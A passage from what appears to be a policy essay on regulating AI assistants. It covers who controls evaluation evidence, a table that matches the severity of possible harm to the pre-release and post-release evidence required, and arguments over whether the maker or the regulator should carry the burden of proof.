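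The hardest problem may be that the company under examination controls the evidence, as Anthropic did when it redacted parts of METR's assessment of its research. Before a trial begins, an outside researcher can negotiate the right to publish, but Paskov and colleagues warn that this can depend on bargaining power. A regulator has more power and could make publication a condition of approval. Companies could give the regulator the full data in confidence and publish a summary that includes the error counts and denominators for both groups.

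### How much evidence to demand, and from whom

The evidence required should depend on how serious the possible harm is and whether anyone can undo it. Demanding a large trial for every assistant would be wasteful.

| Possible harm | Example | Before wide release | After release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor and reversible | A clumsy sentence in a draft | Comparison with the previous version | Logs and complaints |
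| Serious but reversible | A wrongly rejected loan application | Fixed cases, with and without the assistant | Staged release with a waiting group |
| Serious and permanent | A late cancer diagnosis | Randomized trial with a margin set in advance | Staged release with long follow-up |
| Fatal and very rare | A lethal combination of two unusual drugs | Fixed cases designed around the danger, and automatic safeguards | Incident reports and a review of every case |

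Harms in the last row can be too rare for any feasible trial to detect. Requiring such a trial would amount to a ban, so a regulator has to rely more on safeguards that work even if the user doesn't notice the mistake.

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is unclear. In the independent trial of AI Consult, the interval for the odds of hospitalization or death ran from a 70% reduction to a 94% increase. That result is not good enough if the maker has to prove that the assistant is safe, but the assistant stays on the market if the regulator has to prove that it is harmful.

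The main argument for putting the burden of proof on the maker is that the maker controls the release and holds the logs, while an injured patient may not know that the doctor used an assistant. If the regulator had to prove harm, a company could protect itself by not collecting the evidence. The argument against it is that useful assistants also prevent injuries, so a delay harms people who are just as hard to identify. A strict rule could also favor large companies, which can more easily afford trials.

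For serious and permanent harms, the stronger argument is that the maker should have to provide evidence before release, because it can produce that evidence far more cheaply than anyone else. For minor and reversible harms, a regulator should have to show a problem before it intervenes. Where people currently get poor care or none, a temporary license would be a reasonable compromise. The maker could start releasing the assistant in stages immediately, but its license would end on a fixed date unless it had reported results for both the people who had the assistant and those still waiting for it.
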